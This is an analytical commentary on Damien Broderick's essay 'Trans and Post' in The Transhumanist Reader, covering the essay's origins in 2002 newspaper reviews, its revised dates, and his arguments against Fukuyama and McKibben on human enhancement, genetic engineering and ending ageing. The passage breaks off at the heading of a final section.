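# Damien Broderick's essay "Trans and Post" in The Transhumanist Reader

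## The essay, its author and where the text came from

"Trans and Post" is an eight-page essay in which the Australian writer Damien Broderick defends human enhancement, the use of technology to make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than they are by nature. It is chapter 39 of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology about the human future. Broderick spends most of the essay answering two American critics of enhancement, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who each published a book on the subject in the early 2000s.

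Broderick (1944–2025) came from Melbourne and wrote science fiction, literary criticism and popular science. His first professional story appeared in 1964, and his novel *The Dreaming Dragons* (1980) won a Ditmar, one of the main Australian awards for science fiction. According to *Damien Broderick* in AustLit, a database of Australian literature, his doctorate at Deakin University compared how science and literature convey meaning. Critics of the genre know him best for *Reading by Starlight* (1995), where he described the "megatext", the common stock of plots, terms and images that nearly every science fiction writer draws on. Two of his popular science books are relevant to the essay. *The Spike* (1997) is about the technological singularity, a conjectured point at which accelerating technology changes the world beyond prediction, and *The Last Mortal Generation* (1999) is about the prospect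 of ending ageing. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*, he died in Castelo Branco, Portugal, on 19 April 2025.

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Max More, the philosopher who set out the modern version under that name in 1990, gives two readings of the word in the anthology's first chapter. "Trans-humanism" is a philosophy with roots in the Enlightenment that trusts reason and science and holds that progress is possible, though not inevitable. "Transhuman-ism" emphasises his departure from older humanists, who relied on education and culture to improve people, whereas More wants to change the body and brain as well. More had co-founded the Extropy Institute, the first explicitly transhumanist organisation, and by 2013 he ran Alcor, which freezes the dead in the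 hope of reviving them. He and the designer Natasha Vita-More edited the anthology for the academic publisher Wiley-Blackwell. Its 42 chapters, in nine parts, include work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The subtitle describes the essays as "classical and contemporary", so an older text was not unusual in the book.

### The course of the argument

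Broderick opens the essay with More's definitions of a "transhuman" as someone actively preparing to become posthuman and a "posthuman" as a person of unprecedented capacities. He then turns to Fukuyama, who wanted governments to restrict biotechnology to protect a shared human nature. Broderick replies that altered people would still be people, and that disgust at the thought of them resembles older prejudices.

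The second step is genetics, where Broderick draws on the biophysicist Gregory Stock. In *Redesigning Humans*, Stock expected parents to select and eventually improve their children's genes. Broderick turns this idea into a comic sex-education lesson of the future, then explains fairly plainly how doctors might add an extra chromosome to an embryo and, years later, switch on or cut out that chromosome's genes.

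From page 434 the essay discusses death. McKibben thought that endless life would lose its meaning, and Broderick chiefly answers that McKibben cannot know this. In the last page or so, Broderick advises his readers to stay alive and healthy over "the next decade or three", until treatments arrive. He also wants societies that mean to give everyone good health to start with the basics: food for mothers and infants, clean water, sanitation, immunisation and decent medical care. He writes that a world in which only the rich, the powerful and their favourites live long would be the most frightening apartheid one could imagine. He does not think bans would prevent it, and puts his hope in open debate, the free flow of information and people who act on what they learn.

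### Two newspaper reviews

According to a note on its first page, Broderick adapted the essay from his book *Ferocious Minds* (2005). Roughly half of the text, up to the top of page 434, consists of two book reviews he wrote for the *Weekend Australian* newspaper in 2002, with a few insertions. Both reviews also went out on the Extropians mailing list, the forum of the transhumanists around More's institute, and the early versions in the list's archive can be compared with the essay line by line.

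Broderick (2002) posted his review of Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* on 9 June and warned that it was "simplified in the extreme, of course, for a mass audience". His wife, Barbara Lamar, posted the second piece, *Damien Broderick's review of Gregory Stock's new book* (2002), on 1 November.

Broderick often reworked his old texts. In a 2025 obituary for Black Gate, *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944*, Rich Horton recalled that Broderick revised his first published story twice and rewrote his first novel, *Sorcerer's World*, as *The Black Grail*. He revised the two reviews lightly by comparison.

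The Fukuyama pages follow the review almost sentence for sentence. Broderick put the verbs in the past tense, so that "It's refreshing" became "It was refreshing, then, in 2002", and added page references. He also sharpened some phrases. He now called Marx's theory that capitalism must impoverish the workers "failed", and he added stolen passenger jets to the opening, where the terrorists in the review had only homemade bombs. He cut a passage declaring an interest as the author of *The Spike*. The anthology also restores a phrase that an editor at the newspaper had changed. Broderick had written that all humans share certain "species-typical" characteristics, which is Fukuyama's central premise. The editor made this "species' typical", and Broderick complained to the list that it meant close to the opposite.

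Broderick added very little argument, though. His case against Fukuyama in this academic anthology is in substance the one he had described as simplified for newspaper readers. That probably explains why he responds to a book-length position so quickly and with so many jokes.

Broderick cut more from the Stock review, mostly Australian humour, including a crude joke about how the clinic obtains sperm and a remark about thawing ovary tissue. In the review he had wondered whether parents would all want children like the model Elle Macpherson, the television host Eddie McGuire or John Howard, then prime minister. The essay keeps Macpherson but replaces the two men with David Letterman and Richard Nixon. Broderick also inserted a line from Fukuyama about the proper purpose of medicine, which ties the second review to the first, and wrote a short bridge between the two. The body of the essay still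 gives the subtitle of Stock's book as it appeared in the review, *Choosing Our Children's Genes*, but the reference list gives it as *Choosing Our Genes, Changing Our Future*.

The most important change is that Broderick turned two reviews for general readers into a defence of transhumanism. Neither review contains the word "transhumanism" or "transhumanist". In the essay, he ends the Fukuyama part with a new sentence against stigmatising posthumans before they arrive, along with "the transhumanists already here". Straight after the last line of the Stock review, he goes on to announce that the true goal of transhumanism is to defeat ageing and death. Some of this rewriting presumably dates from *Ferocious Minds*, which came between the reviews and the essay.

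### The moved dates

Broderick also changed nearly every date by which a reader could tell when he was writing.

| | Reviews, 2002 | Essay, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the sex-education lesson | 2032 | 2050 |
| Dates that might seem "laughably too soon" | 2012, 2022 | 2020, 2030 |
| Date for which the technology might still seem unthinkable | 2092 | "2100-plus" |
| Past year at the same distance | 1912 | 1910 |
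| First success of in vitro fertilisation | five years off "three decades ago" | 1978 |
| Age of the phrase "Brave New World" as a cliché | 70 years | "a human lifetime" |

In 2002 he had worked in round distances from the present. The lesson lay thirty years ahead, the two early dates lay ten and twenty years ahead, and 2092 was as far in the future as 1912 was in the past. The new figures do not fit 2013 in this way. The years 1910 and 2100 are equally far from 2005, which would suggest that he changed them for *Ferocious Minds*. But 2020 and 2030 are ten and twenty years after 2010, and 1910 is exactly a century before it, so he may equally have done the sums again on the way to the anthology. ("2100-plus" is loose enough for either.)

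Broderick probably made the change, whenever he did it, because 2012 was over by the time the anthology came out and could no longer be offered as a daringly early date. He postponed the lesson by eighteen years, more than he needed to, since only eleven separate the review from the anthology. The scene was thirty years away for a reader in 2002 and thirty-seven for a reader in 2013.

It would be unfair to call this a failed forecast, since Broderick calls the lesson a fairytale and, in both versions, answers "Perhaps" when he asks whether the early dates are laughable. Still, he gives a reason to take them seriously: some of the novelties "already exist, in a small way". He repeats this reason word for word in 2002 and 2013. If the same evidence could make 2012 thinkable in 2002 and 2020 thinkable in 2013, it was little help in setting the date. It supports the weaker claim that such technology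 will arrive at some point.

Broderick updated the years but not the science. In the essay, cloned babies are still expected "any day", doctors are still testing gene therapy on Amish people with a rare inherited liver disease, and in vitro fertilisation still accounts for about 1 percent of children. Early artificial chromosomes suitable for humans "exist", in the present tense, as they did in the newspaper. Stock is still director of a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, although the notes on contributors in the same volume list him as its former director and the chief executive of Signum Biosciences. When the first half of the essay describes the state of biotechnology, "now" and "already" therefore mean 2002, though the note about *Ferocious Minds* would lead a careful reader to assume 2005 at the earliest.

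### The pages on death

The origins of the second half are less clear-cut. Broderick cannot have written the reply to McKibben before 2003, when McKibben's *Enough* came out, and he quotes a *New Scientist* interview from that year with Cynthia Kenyon, who had lengthened the lives of worms by changing their genes. He also says he has been publishing fiction for more than 40 years. If he is counting from his first professional story, he wrote that sentence in 2004 or later, which would fit *Ferocious Minds* well. He updated this half more than the first. He refers to "former President Bush" and to the Great Recession at the end of the century's first decade, so he must have revised these pages after Bush left office in January 2009.

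Yet it also contains some of the oldest sentences in the essay. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson answered in June 1998, Broderick wrote that death will not go away "unless we make it go away", and that this is perhaps achievable for the first time since single-celled life appeared on the planet. Hanson (1998) quoted both sentences, objecting that other causes of death would replace the present ones. Both appear unchanged in the anthology, fifteen years later. In what is probably the end of the same message, Broderick urged people to learn to think clearly about death before science puts it "to rout", if it ever does. He left that more hesitant passage out of the essay.

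*The Last Mortal Generation*, which followed in 1999, is an obvious candidate for the source of the rest. Koval, in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*, describes it as a book about the laboratory work then under way towards immortality. A hostile reader's review, which Broderick (2000) passed on to the mailing list in *as others see us*, includes the book's line that people now living might be the last who must die simply because they can do nothing about it. In the essay he expresses the same thought by picturing a prisoner under the executioner's sword while the pardon is already on its way. The wording differs, though, and Broderick does not list the book among his references.

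A newspaper review of McKibben would complete the pattern of the first half, but none has been found. That leaves Broderick's *Ferocious Minds*, the only source that the anthology credits. The publisher's description of the book includes the questions of whether science can find cures for ageing "and perhaps for death itself", and whether it should, so the book at least covered the subject in 2005. Broderick most likely combined passages from the late 1990s with a new reply to McKibben for that book, then lightly revised the result for More and Vita-More after 2009. It remains uncertain how much of the wording he settled at each stage.

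## Transhuman, posthuman and the argument over human nature

Broderick placed two definitions before the essay's first line and credited both to More in a note. A transhuman is "someone actively preparing for becoming posthuman", who sees radical possibilities ahead, plans for them and "takes every current option for self-enhancement". Posthumans are "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity" who can reprogram themselves and might live forever. The first definition concerns what people do and expect, so someone with an ordinary body could meet it, while someone with an artificial heart who never thinks about the future would not. The second concerns what a being can do, whatever its attitude.

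Other transhumanists defined the terms differently. In the anthology's first chapter, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More writes that the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030, used "transhuman" in 1972 and went on to apply it to people in transition from human to posthuman. People could pass through this stage without meaning to. More describes posthumans as free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with far greater mental powers and more refined emotions.

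Nick Bostrom gives the most exact test for being posthuman in chapter 3 of More and Vita-More. On his definition, a posthuman has at least one of three central capacities (staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling) far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Somebody who was still vigorous at 170 but had an average mind would pass Bostrom's test and, on a strict reading, fail the one Broderick quotes, which combines physical, intellectual and psychological capacity.

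Broderick doesn't keep to his own definitions. In the body of the essay he imagines an "early transhuman adoption of patches and revamps", then "a genuinely posthuman state" in which augmented people meet or perhaps blend with AI minds. This follows FM-2030's sequence of stages and leaves out the preparing and planning. After the pages on Fukuyama he stops using the word "posthuman".

### Are posthumans human?

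More writes that by applying technology to ourselves we can become "something no longer accurately described as human". Broderick borrows More's definition but contradicts him about what it covers. He writes that cloned humans will be human, "even those who are posthuman", and so will ageless people with extra genes.

More's chapter quotes a closer match for Broderick's view from the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 used "transhumanism" to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The philosopher Russell Blackford, whose chapter comes just before Broderick's, is somewhere in between, since he expects posthumans to be continuous with us but unlike us in many ways. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) separates transhumanists from posthumanists by this question. On its account, transhumanists think humans will become posthumans as apes became humans, by gradual development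 of the same kind of thing, while posthumanists think becoming posthuman means becoming something else. Judged by that one sentence of More's, Broderick is a more orthodox transhumanist than More.

How much this matters varies across the essay's four cases. A child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has ordinary capacities and no plans to become posthuman, so it is neither transhuman nor posthuman on More's or Bostrom's definitions, and nobody doubts that it is human. The same goes for a clone. In *The clone wars*, an online debate with Fukuyama for the magazine *Reason* in March 2002, Stock called a clone a delayed identical twin. Broderick is plainly right that clones would be human, but this is easy to accept because a clone has no new capacities. The example therefore doesn't support his argument about posthumans, who have new capacities by definition.

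An ageless person with added genes is harder to classify. She would pass Bostrom's test if she stayed healthy long enough. If her parents had chosen the genes, she would not be transhuman in More's sense until she was old enough to make plans, although FM-2030 might have counted her from birth. It still seems natural to call her human, since she would grow up, talk and form attachments much as other people do.

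If a mind merged with AI, it would no longer be clear what "human" means. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, examines the idea that technical change could make our descendants, including artificial ones, cease to be human. He takes up Vernor Vinge's suggestion that a superintelligent machine might have no awareness of itself as a lasting subject. Autonomy and responsibility would then not apply to it, and transhumanists would have helped to make a being whose life they could not call good or bad. Broderick mentions blending with AI in half a sentence and never asks whether the result would be human.

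Much of Broderick's conflict with More disappears if they mean different things by "human". More is describing capacities, while Broderick is making the moral claim that altered people should count as our equals. Bostrom treats moral status as a separate question and assumes, for his purposes, that human and posthuman persons would have the same status. The definition Broderick quotes begins with "persons", which could have given him a basis for equal rights that did not depend on species. He instead argued that posthumans are human, probably because Fukuyama had made rights depend on being human.

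### Fukuyama's argument

In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama starts from the claim that human beings share a nature. This nature limits how they live but does not dictate it, since they learn from one another and their customs vary enormously. He thinks socialist states failed partly because they expected people to care for mankind as they do for family and friends.

Fukuyama then bases dignity and rights on this nature. He calls the argument Aristotelian and says that his reasons for caution have nothing to do with religion. His favourite illustration is Thomas Jefferson's remark that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a few born booted and spurred to ride them. He thinks political equality rests on this natural equality. Later in the book he names the shared essence "Factor X". Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*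 reproduces the passage in which Fukuyama refuses to reduce it to reason, language, moral choice or emotion. For him, Factor X is all of these combined in a whole person, together with the genetic endowment that lets someone become a whole person.

Fukuyama next claims that biotechnology can alter human nature through drugs that reshape personality, much longer lives, and genetic engineering. Human nature withstood the labour camps and propaganda of the twentieth century's social planners, but their successors may have tools that work directly on the brain and the genes.

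These three claims don't yet show that anything bad will happen. A change that made everyone a little kinder at once would alter human nature but leave people as equal as before. Fukuyama gives two reasons to expect harm. In a May 2002 talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future* (Fukuyama 2002), he predicted that elites would use enhancement first and embed their social advantages in their children's genes, until some people really were born with boots and others with saddles. In *Transhumanism* (Fukuyama 2004), he added that our good traits are bound up with our bad ones. He argued that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either, so nobody could foresee what changing one trait would do to the rest. When the podcaster Joseph Walker later asked him whether upgrading everybody at the same moment would be less bad, Fukuyama answered that there were many dangers, and that unanticipated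 consequences were among the most powerful (Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*).

Fukuyama concludes that states must control the technology, through international rules if necessary. Broderick describes this as a wish to "outlaw" radical changes to the human genome and even embryo selection. Fukuyama's own statements are milder. In *Our Posthuman Future* he asks for institutions that can tell good uses from bad, and looks for a middle ground between permitting everything and banning promising research. In the debate with Stock he denied wanting "a ban on wide swaths of future technology", though he did support a ban on reproductive cloning. He wanted to permit therapy and restrain enhancement. Stock replied that this would outlaw a whole class of benefits, and that the line between therapy and enhancement could not be maintained. A treatment that slowed ageing,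 for example, would enhance healthy people but also delay cancer, dementia and heart disease.

 

The word "outlaw" is therefore roughly fair for redesigning healthy people but too strong for screening embryos against disease. *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, found Fukuyama's worry compelling but his framework for governing the technology less persuasive.

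### Broderick's replies

Broderick does not object to the idea of a shared human nature, and notes that the life sciences increasingly accept it. He agrees with Fukuyama that technology can change human nature, and expects more change than Fukuyama does because he adds AI and molecular manufacturing (the proposed building of goods atom by atom) to the technologies involved. But he disputes that altered people would lose their dignity or harm everyone else's.

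Broderick begins by saying that many people reject cloning out of disgust, the "yuck factor" he associates with the bioethicist Leon Kass, and that the same feeling once supported racism, homophobia and prejudice against the disabled. This is a good reason not to let disgust settle the matter. But Fukuyama's opening chapter argues from human nature and political equality, so Broderick's reply doesn't address it. The comparison with racism is also weaker than it looks. Fukuyama says that women and black people won equal rights as the supposed differences in intelligence or temperament proved to be false. The differences between humans and posthumans would be real, since the purpose of making posthumans would be to produce them.

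Broderick then asks why "more-than-ordinary human beings" should be "somehow less than human". This is a fair question about Factor X, but Fukuyama is at least as worried about the people who stay ordinary. In his 2004 article, he asks what rights enhanced people would claim and how these would compare with the rights of those left behind. Showing that every posthuman was fully human would not answer that question.

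Broderick could have used a better objection to Fukuyama, one that Levy raised in *Our Posthuman Future*, a 2002 review of Fukuyama's book. Levy complained that Factor X amounts to saying that humans are human because they are human. If rights rest on human nature, he argued, Fukuyama must say which parts of it support which rights. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a longer life or a better memory would endanger any right. *Human nature and the transhuman* (2026) addresses a more basic assumption behind the moral objection to replacing human nature, which is that this nature has a purpose it is wrong to thwart. Those who reject that assumption have to judge enhancement by something else, such as its consequences or people's autonomy. Broderick clearly rejects it, but he never says so.

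Broderick's argument about emotion is stronger. He complains that Fukuyama keeps evoking Mr Spock, the unemotional half-alien of *Star Trek*, without explaining why enhanced people should feel less rather than more. Bostrom's definition supports him, since it counts a greater capacity for feeling as one way of being posthuman. Fukuyama's point about linked traits is a partial answer, and it applies directly to More's example of refined emotion, "more joy, less anger". But the point shows only that tampering is risky, and gives no reason to expect that enhanced people would be unemotional.

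Broderick's last reply is about inequality. He admits that a widening rift between genetic haves and have-nots is possible, but it reminds him of Marx's prediction that capitalism would make the poor ever poorer. His parents raised six children in comparative poverty, but he now has comforts such as a big computer screen and a microwaved drink. He concludes that wealth from knowledge tends to spread, even in the Third World.

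This is weak evidence for such a large claim. One family's history shows that people can become better off in absolute terms, whereas Fukuyama fears a relative gap. A more careful discussion appears in chapter 37 of More and Vita-More, to which Broderick contributed another part. It describes how mobile phones in Sweden went from a yuppie's toy to a common possession, but it also compares how fast technology spreads with how fast new technology appears, and concludes that neither is obviously faster in the long run. Genes added to embryos are a worse case than phones, because an adult who missed them at conception can't buy them later.

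Stock gave a stronger reply in the *Reason* debate, where he argued that bans would reserve the technology for the rich. Germany treated embryo screening as a crime, so wealthy Germans went to Brussels or London for it. Fukuyama countered with South Korea, where cheap scans and abortion had at one point produced 122 boys for every 100 girls. The government enforced its laws against sex selection and brought the ratio much closer to even. Both examples are evidence of what regulation does, and Broderick's essay offers no such evidence.

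### The sex-education lesson and its genetics

In the lesson that Broderick based on Stock's *Redesigning Humans*, making a baby takes a Mummy, a Daddy and an "Optimist", a specialist formally called a Clinical Optimalizator in California. She uses a gene chip to pick the parents' cells with the fewest bad mutations. Then she adds a pair of artificial chromosomes that correct remaining errors and carry extra genes for resistance to infection and mental illness, fast thinking and long life. The Pope has banned natural reproduction because it wastes so many embryos, and only "filthy perverts and criminals" still risk it.

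The joke reverses who feels disgust, which fits Broderick's argument about the yuck factor. But it also fits Fukuyama, who asked in 2004 whether anyone could refuse to follow if some people moved ahead, because nobody in this classroom can. The teacher adds that choosing a baby's sex is illegal, a rule Fukuyama would have approved of and Stock thought intrusive.

Sorting embryos was the most realistic part. In 2002, as Stock explained in the debate, laboratories could already remove one cell from a six-cell embryo, read its genes and let the parents decide whether to implant the embryo. Sorting only selects among the gene combinations the parents happen to produce. An artificial chromosome would add new genes, separate from a person's normal 46 chromosomes. Broderick says researchers routinely used such chromosomes in bacteria and yeast.

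Broderick repeats Stock's proposal for a molecular switch that could remove an added gene if it proved disastrous. Engineers would place a short DNA sequence called loxP on each side of the new gene. An enzyme called CRE recognises loxP, cuts the DNA at both copies, removes the gene between them and joins the ends. Human cells do not make CRE, so the gene would stay in place until somebody supplied the enzyme. Other genes could lie dormant through childhood, and the adult could then decide whether to turn them on.

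That last idea is the most interesting because it gives some of the choice back to the child. It would not work for everything in the lesson, since genes that correct an embryo's errors must act at once. Removal is also harder than Broderick suggests when he says that CRE could be taken as a pill. The gut would digest the enzyme, so in practice the pill would have to be a drug that activates a CRE gene doctors had also built in. The drug would have to reach nearly every cell that mattered, and it could not undo harm already done. Fukuyama worried in the debate that some genetic effects might not show for decades.

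Broderick also wants to show that people would accept such techniques. His example is the Amish, who avoid cars and television but were trying gene therapy for Crigler–Najjar syndrome, in which the liver lacks a working enzyme and a toxic waste product builds up in the blood. Children do not inherit the changes this therapy makes. It also treats a dangerous disease, which Fukuyama wanted to allow, so Amish enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that people would accept enhancement. Vaccination is a better comparison, because doctors vaccinate healthy babies to make them more resistant than they would naturally be. Stock expected "germinal choice technology", his term for selecting or altering the genes of embryos, to start in a similar way, by removing causes of misery. He would leave most decisions to parents.

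Embryo selection has since advanced the most. By 2025 several American companies were selling IVF patients tests that rank embryos by their estimated risk of common diseases and, in some cases, by predicted intelligence, although choosing among a handful of embryos is expected to bring only a small gain. Heritable editing has barely begun. Walker counted three children born from edited embryos, all in China: twins in 2018 and a third child in 2019. His notes on the book describe a de facto worldwide moratorium on clinical use. Fukuyama told him the barriers were still fairly high but he expected it to happen. In 2023 European doctors reported that three patients with Crigler–Najjar syndrome could stop their daily light treatment after receiving the higher dose of a gene therapy. The therapy was still in trials in 2025, more than twenty years after Broderick's review.

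## Whether defeating ageing and death would be good

After discussing genetics, Broderick writes that the "true goal of transhumanism is the defeat of aging and death". Other contributors to the anthology define the aim more broadly. Max More wants to overcome all biological limits, including those on intelligence, and Bostrom considers a long healthy life only one of three ways of being posthuman. A woman who wanted a vastly better memory and was content to die at 85 could be a transhumanist in More's sense without sharing Broderick's goal.

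Broderick might have answered that ending ageing has to come first because other enhancements are no use to the dead, but that would only make it the most urgent goal. He also had a personal stake, since he had written a book about ending ageing and McKibben had criticised his views on the subject.

The phrase "aging and death" also combines very different aims. One treatment might keep people healthy until 110, after which they would decline and die as people do now. A more powerful one might stop ageing and make people "emortal", though they could still die by accident, violence or choice. Immortal people could not die at all. Broderick shifts between these aims. He defends "healthy life extension" and writes about "emortals", but also about a "deathless society" and the "first immortal generation".

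If emortals each had a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying every year, half would be dead within about 690 years, and a little over a third would reach 1,000. Most of Broderick's arguments concern lives like these, so "the defeat of death" overstates what he is defending. He half admits this when he hopes to go on publishing fiction for centuries "if I don't die too soon".

### McKibben's case

McKibben adapted part of *Enough* into an essay, *Passing On*, for the magazine Creative Nonfiction. It opens with his visit to Rael, a former sportswriter who said that aliens had abducted him and who promised eternal life through cloning. McKibben then lists respectable scientists who, he thinks, hold much the same worldview, including Cynthia Kenyon, whose worms Broderick cites in support of the opposing view. He finds the benefits they promise banal. They say that people who lived forever would get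 really good at the piano, and he replies that Mozart did his work before he was 35.

He thinks this longing comes from isolation. Americans have fewer close friends than they had fifty years ago and little practical need of their neighbours, so they can't imagine the world going on without them. He gives two reasons why endless life would be worse than it sounds. Without mortality, all moments would be equal, and there would be no right time to mourn or rejoice. There would also be no sacrifice, by which he chiefly means the everyday heroism of bringing up a child who will one day replace you. He concludes that meaning depends on transience and that the joy of an endless life would "melt away like ice cream on an August afternoon", a line Broderick quotes from the book.

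McKibben allows that the good things in life may survive a "gradual lengthening" of lifespan, but he objects to removing the outer limit, which he puts at 120 years at best. He and Broderick could therefore agree about a treatment that keeps people well to 110. Broderick misses this and describes McKibben as finding something "unhinged" in the mere wish not to decline and die at 80 or so.

The word "unhinged" is less of an insult in McKibben's book than in Broderick's quotation. The theologian Russell Moore (2007), in *enough is not enough*, quotes McKibben's proposal to define a human being as "any creature unhinged at the prospect of dying", which applies the word to everybody. Still, McKibben says in the adapted essay that it's hard to imagine people more "freaked out" by mortality than these scientists, and Broderick can fairly object to that. Broderick says he is outraged by the waste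 of death rather than afraid of it. In any case, people can want something out of fear and still be right to want it.

### Broderick's replies

Broderick asks how McKibben can know that people aged 1,000 would be miserable, and says he doesn't know either. That is a fair reply to the ice cream sentence, though McKibben is more cautious elsewhere in the adapted essay, saying only that losing meaning is "at least as likely" as losing pain. But the same objection applies to Broderick, who also makes a prediction about a life nobody has lived when he tells readers that anyone who chooses to leave will miss "some very interesting and rewarding times".

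Broderick adds that even if the very old did suffer from emptiness, someone might find a cure. This reply works if the emptiness is something like depression. But if McKibben is right that the lives themselves would have lost their meaning, a drug that made people feel better would not restore it.

Broderick's best reply is that emortals could still choose to die. Some would break under constant change and do so, "either in despair or with dignity", and he thinks that must be their privilege. An emortal who dislikes a very long life can end it, while someone who dies at 80 never gets the chance to find out whether they would like one. McKibben could object that people can't opt out of a society so easily. Moore quotes McKibben's remark that people who keep their television in the closet "still live in a TV society". Similarly, a woman who refused treatment would grow old among people who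 had accepted it, and might die before all of her grandparents.

Broderick also argues that a longer life gives people more time to mature, love, help, build and take responsibility. He offers this mainly as an answer to religion, because he suspects that McKibben's certainty comes from traditional Christian beliefs. He says a loving God would hardly resent people for living well and long. But McKibben's arguments in *Passing On* are about time and children, and do not appeal to God's will.

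The argument about time is weak against emortality. Children would still grow up, friends would still move away, and an accident could end any of it, so an emortal's moments would not all be alike. The argument about children is harder to answer. McKibben quotes Michael West, then head of Advanced Cell Technology, who admitted that slowing death would add to overpopulation and proposed to "limit new entrants to the human race". Broderick says nothing about this. If few people die, a society must either keep growing or have few births. With few births, many adults would never have the responsibility for children that Broderick counts among the benefits of a long life.

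### The prisoner's consolation

An earlier and angrier version of Broderick's case appears in chapter 37, where David Brin and other writers comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Broderick disputes the claim that life is sweet only because we lose it. He grants that hunger improves a meal, but asks whether freedom depends on a slave underclass, or whether we enjoy our health only because somebody might die in agony from cancer. He calls accepting death a "doctrine of cowed consolation", like the excuses of prisoners who see no way to escape a cruel captor.

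These examples show that a good thing can keep its value when its opposite disappears. The comparison with prisoners proves less. It suggests why people might talk themselves into accepting death, but a belief that consoles someone may still be true. It also assumes that death is like a captor, which McKibben disputes.

Broderick's account of how a short life narrows people's ambitions is more useful. He writes that we spend a quarter of a century learning to be human and may lose another quarter-century or more to failing health. Friends laugh at a middle-aged person who takes up the violin or a new language, and call it a midlife crisis. With more healthy decades ahead, such projects would look sensible. McKibben mocked a similar argument about the piano, but Mozart is a poor answer to it because most people lack his talent and need the time.

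### Would an endless life become tedious?

In "The Makropulos Case", a chapter of *Problems of the Self* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams made a stronger argument than McKibben's. The title comes from Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that stops her ageing for 300 years. She finds her life dull and empty, refuses to drink again and soon dies.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020) set out Williams's reasoning in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. Some of our desires are conditional on being alive. We want oxygen because we want to live, but wanting it gives us no reason to live. Other desires, which Williams calls categorical, do give us a reason, such as wanting to finish a novel or see our children grow up. Williams thinks that every categorical desire runs out eventually, because given enough time a person either satisfies it or loses interest. She will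 then be unbearably bored unless she acquires new desires. But if new desires replace all the old ones, her character will have changed so much that, as she is now, she has no reason to want that future.

Pereira and Timmerman make this last step more plausible with an example from Jeff McMahan. A 20-year-old with five years to live can take a cure that gives her about sixty more happy years. The cure will also make her hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her closest friends and pursue projects that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

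Some of Broderick's replies do not answer Williams's argument. Williams argues from how desires work, so he does not need to know the moods of people aged 1,000. A cure for boredom would not solve the problem he raises either, if it worked by giving people new desires and so a new character.

One answer to the claim that immortality must be boring is that some projects never end. Pereira and Timmerman report an example from Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, who reject the claim in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014): someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, because authors keep writing more. Broderick's example in chapter 37 is science, where he thinks there may be no limit to what we can discover. Shelly Kagan objects that an unfinished project can still lose its appeal, because after billions of great works of art, the next would be new but not fresh. Fischer replies that we can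 enjoy many pleasures again if we space them out, such as listening to a favourite song. That seems right about songs, but it's less clear that hearing one again would give anyone a reason to stay alive.

The better answer to Williams is that people change gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell points out that a person's projects overlap "like the threads in a rope", so nobody would wake up after 1,000 years with a wholly new character, as McMahan's patient does. Marya Schechtman objects that people can lose their identity slowly too, and one might indeed dread gradually becoming an extremist. But David Benatar notes that on Williams's reasoning young children would have no reason to grow up, since adults have almost none of a child's ambitions. Either Pereira or Timmerman (they don't say which) wanted to be a professional footballer and would have found a philosopher's life alien, yet he still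 had good reason to reach adulthood. If gradual change does not make it pointless for an 8-year-old to live to 40, a defender of Williams has to explain why it would make it pointless for a 40-year-old to live to 400.

Williams still has defenders. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, applies the argument to radical life extension and describes the danger as becoming indifferent to the world and ourselves. The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends the weaker conclusion that a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but nobody has good reason to count on being one of them.

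An emortal, though, risks little by living longer, because she can still choose to die. Elina was emortal, and she stopped taking the elixir when she had had enough. If Williams is right, every emortal should stop sooner or later, but his argument doesn't establish whether that would be after 150 years or 15,000, so it is no reason to refuse the first extra century. When an interviewer asked Kenyon in Discover's *Biologist Cynthia Kenyon on Aging* whether she would be tired of her work by 150, she said she might change jobs and try finance.

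### Longer life for a few

Even if a longer life would be good for the person who has it, it might be bad for everyone else. Broderick's and McKibben's worries about this are more alike than either seems to notice. Broderick fears an "apartheid" in which only a small elite lives long. McKibben fears that genetic engineering will turn rich children into a superspecies and leave the poor behind, according to the review of his book *Enough* in Kirkus Reviews.

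Broderick says that this "is not the transhumanist objective". That may be so, but people can create an apartheid without aiming at one. His practical proposals are basic public health measures, such as clean water and immunisation, which are a sensible place to start. Pinnelli, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, describe ageing as already highly unequal, because education, income, work, pollution and access to prevention shape people's health long before they are old. They expect the number of people aged 60 or over to double between 2020 and 2050, to 2.1 billion, with more than two-thirds of them in low- and middle-income countries.

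But clean water would not give a poor person access to an expensive anti-ageing drug. Broderick doesn't discuss who would pay for such a drug, how long a patent should keep its price high, or who should get it first if supplies were short. He leaves these questions to open debate and people "acting as free men and women". He may well be right that bans would not prevent unequal access, since the rich can travel for treatment, but he doesn't propose a policy that would.

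How much unequal access matters depends on the treatment. Ten more healthy years for the rich would widen an existing gap. An ageless elite would be a new kind of problem, because its members could hold their wealth and offices for centuries, and death is now one of the few things that reliably removes a dictator. Unequal access does not justify withholding a treatment from everyone, just as a shortage of kidneys does not justify ending transplants. But more powerful treatments need more detailed plans for sharing them, and Broderick's plan is equally vague for every treatment.

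### Worms and people

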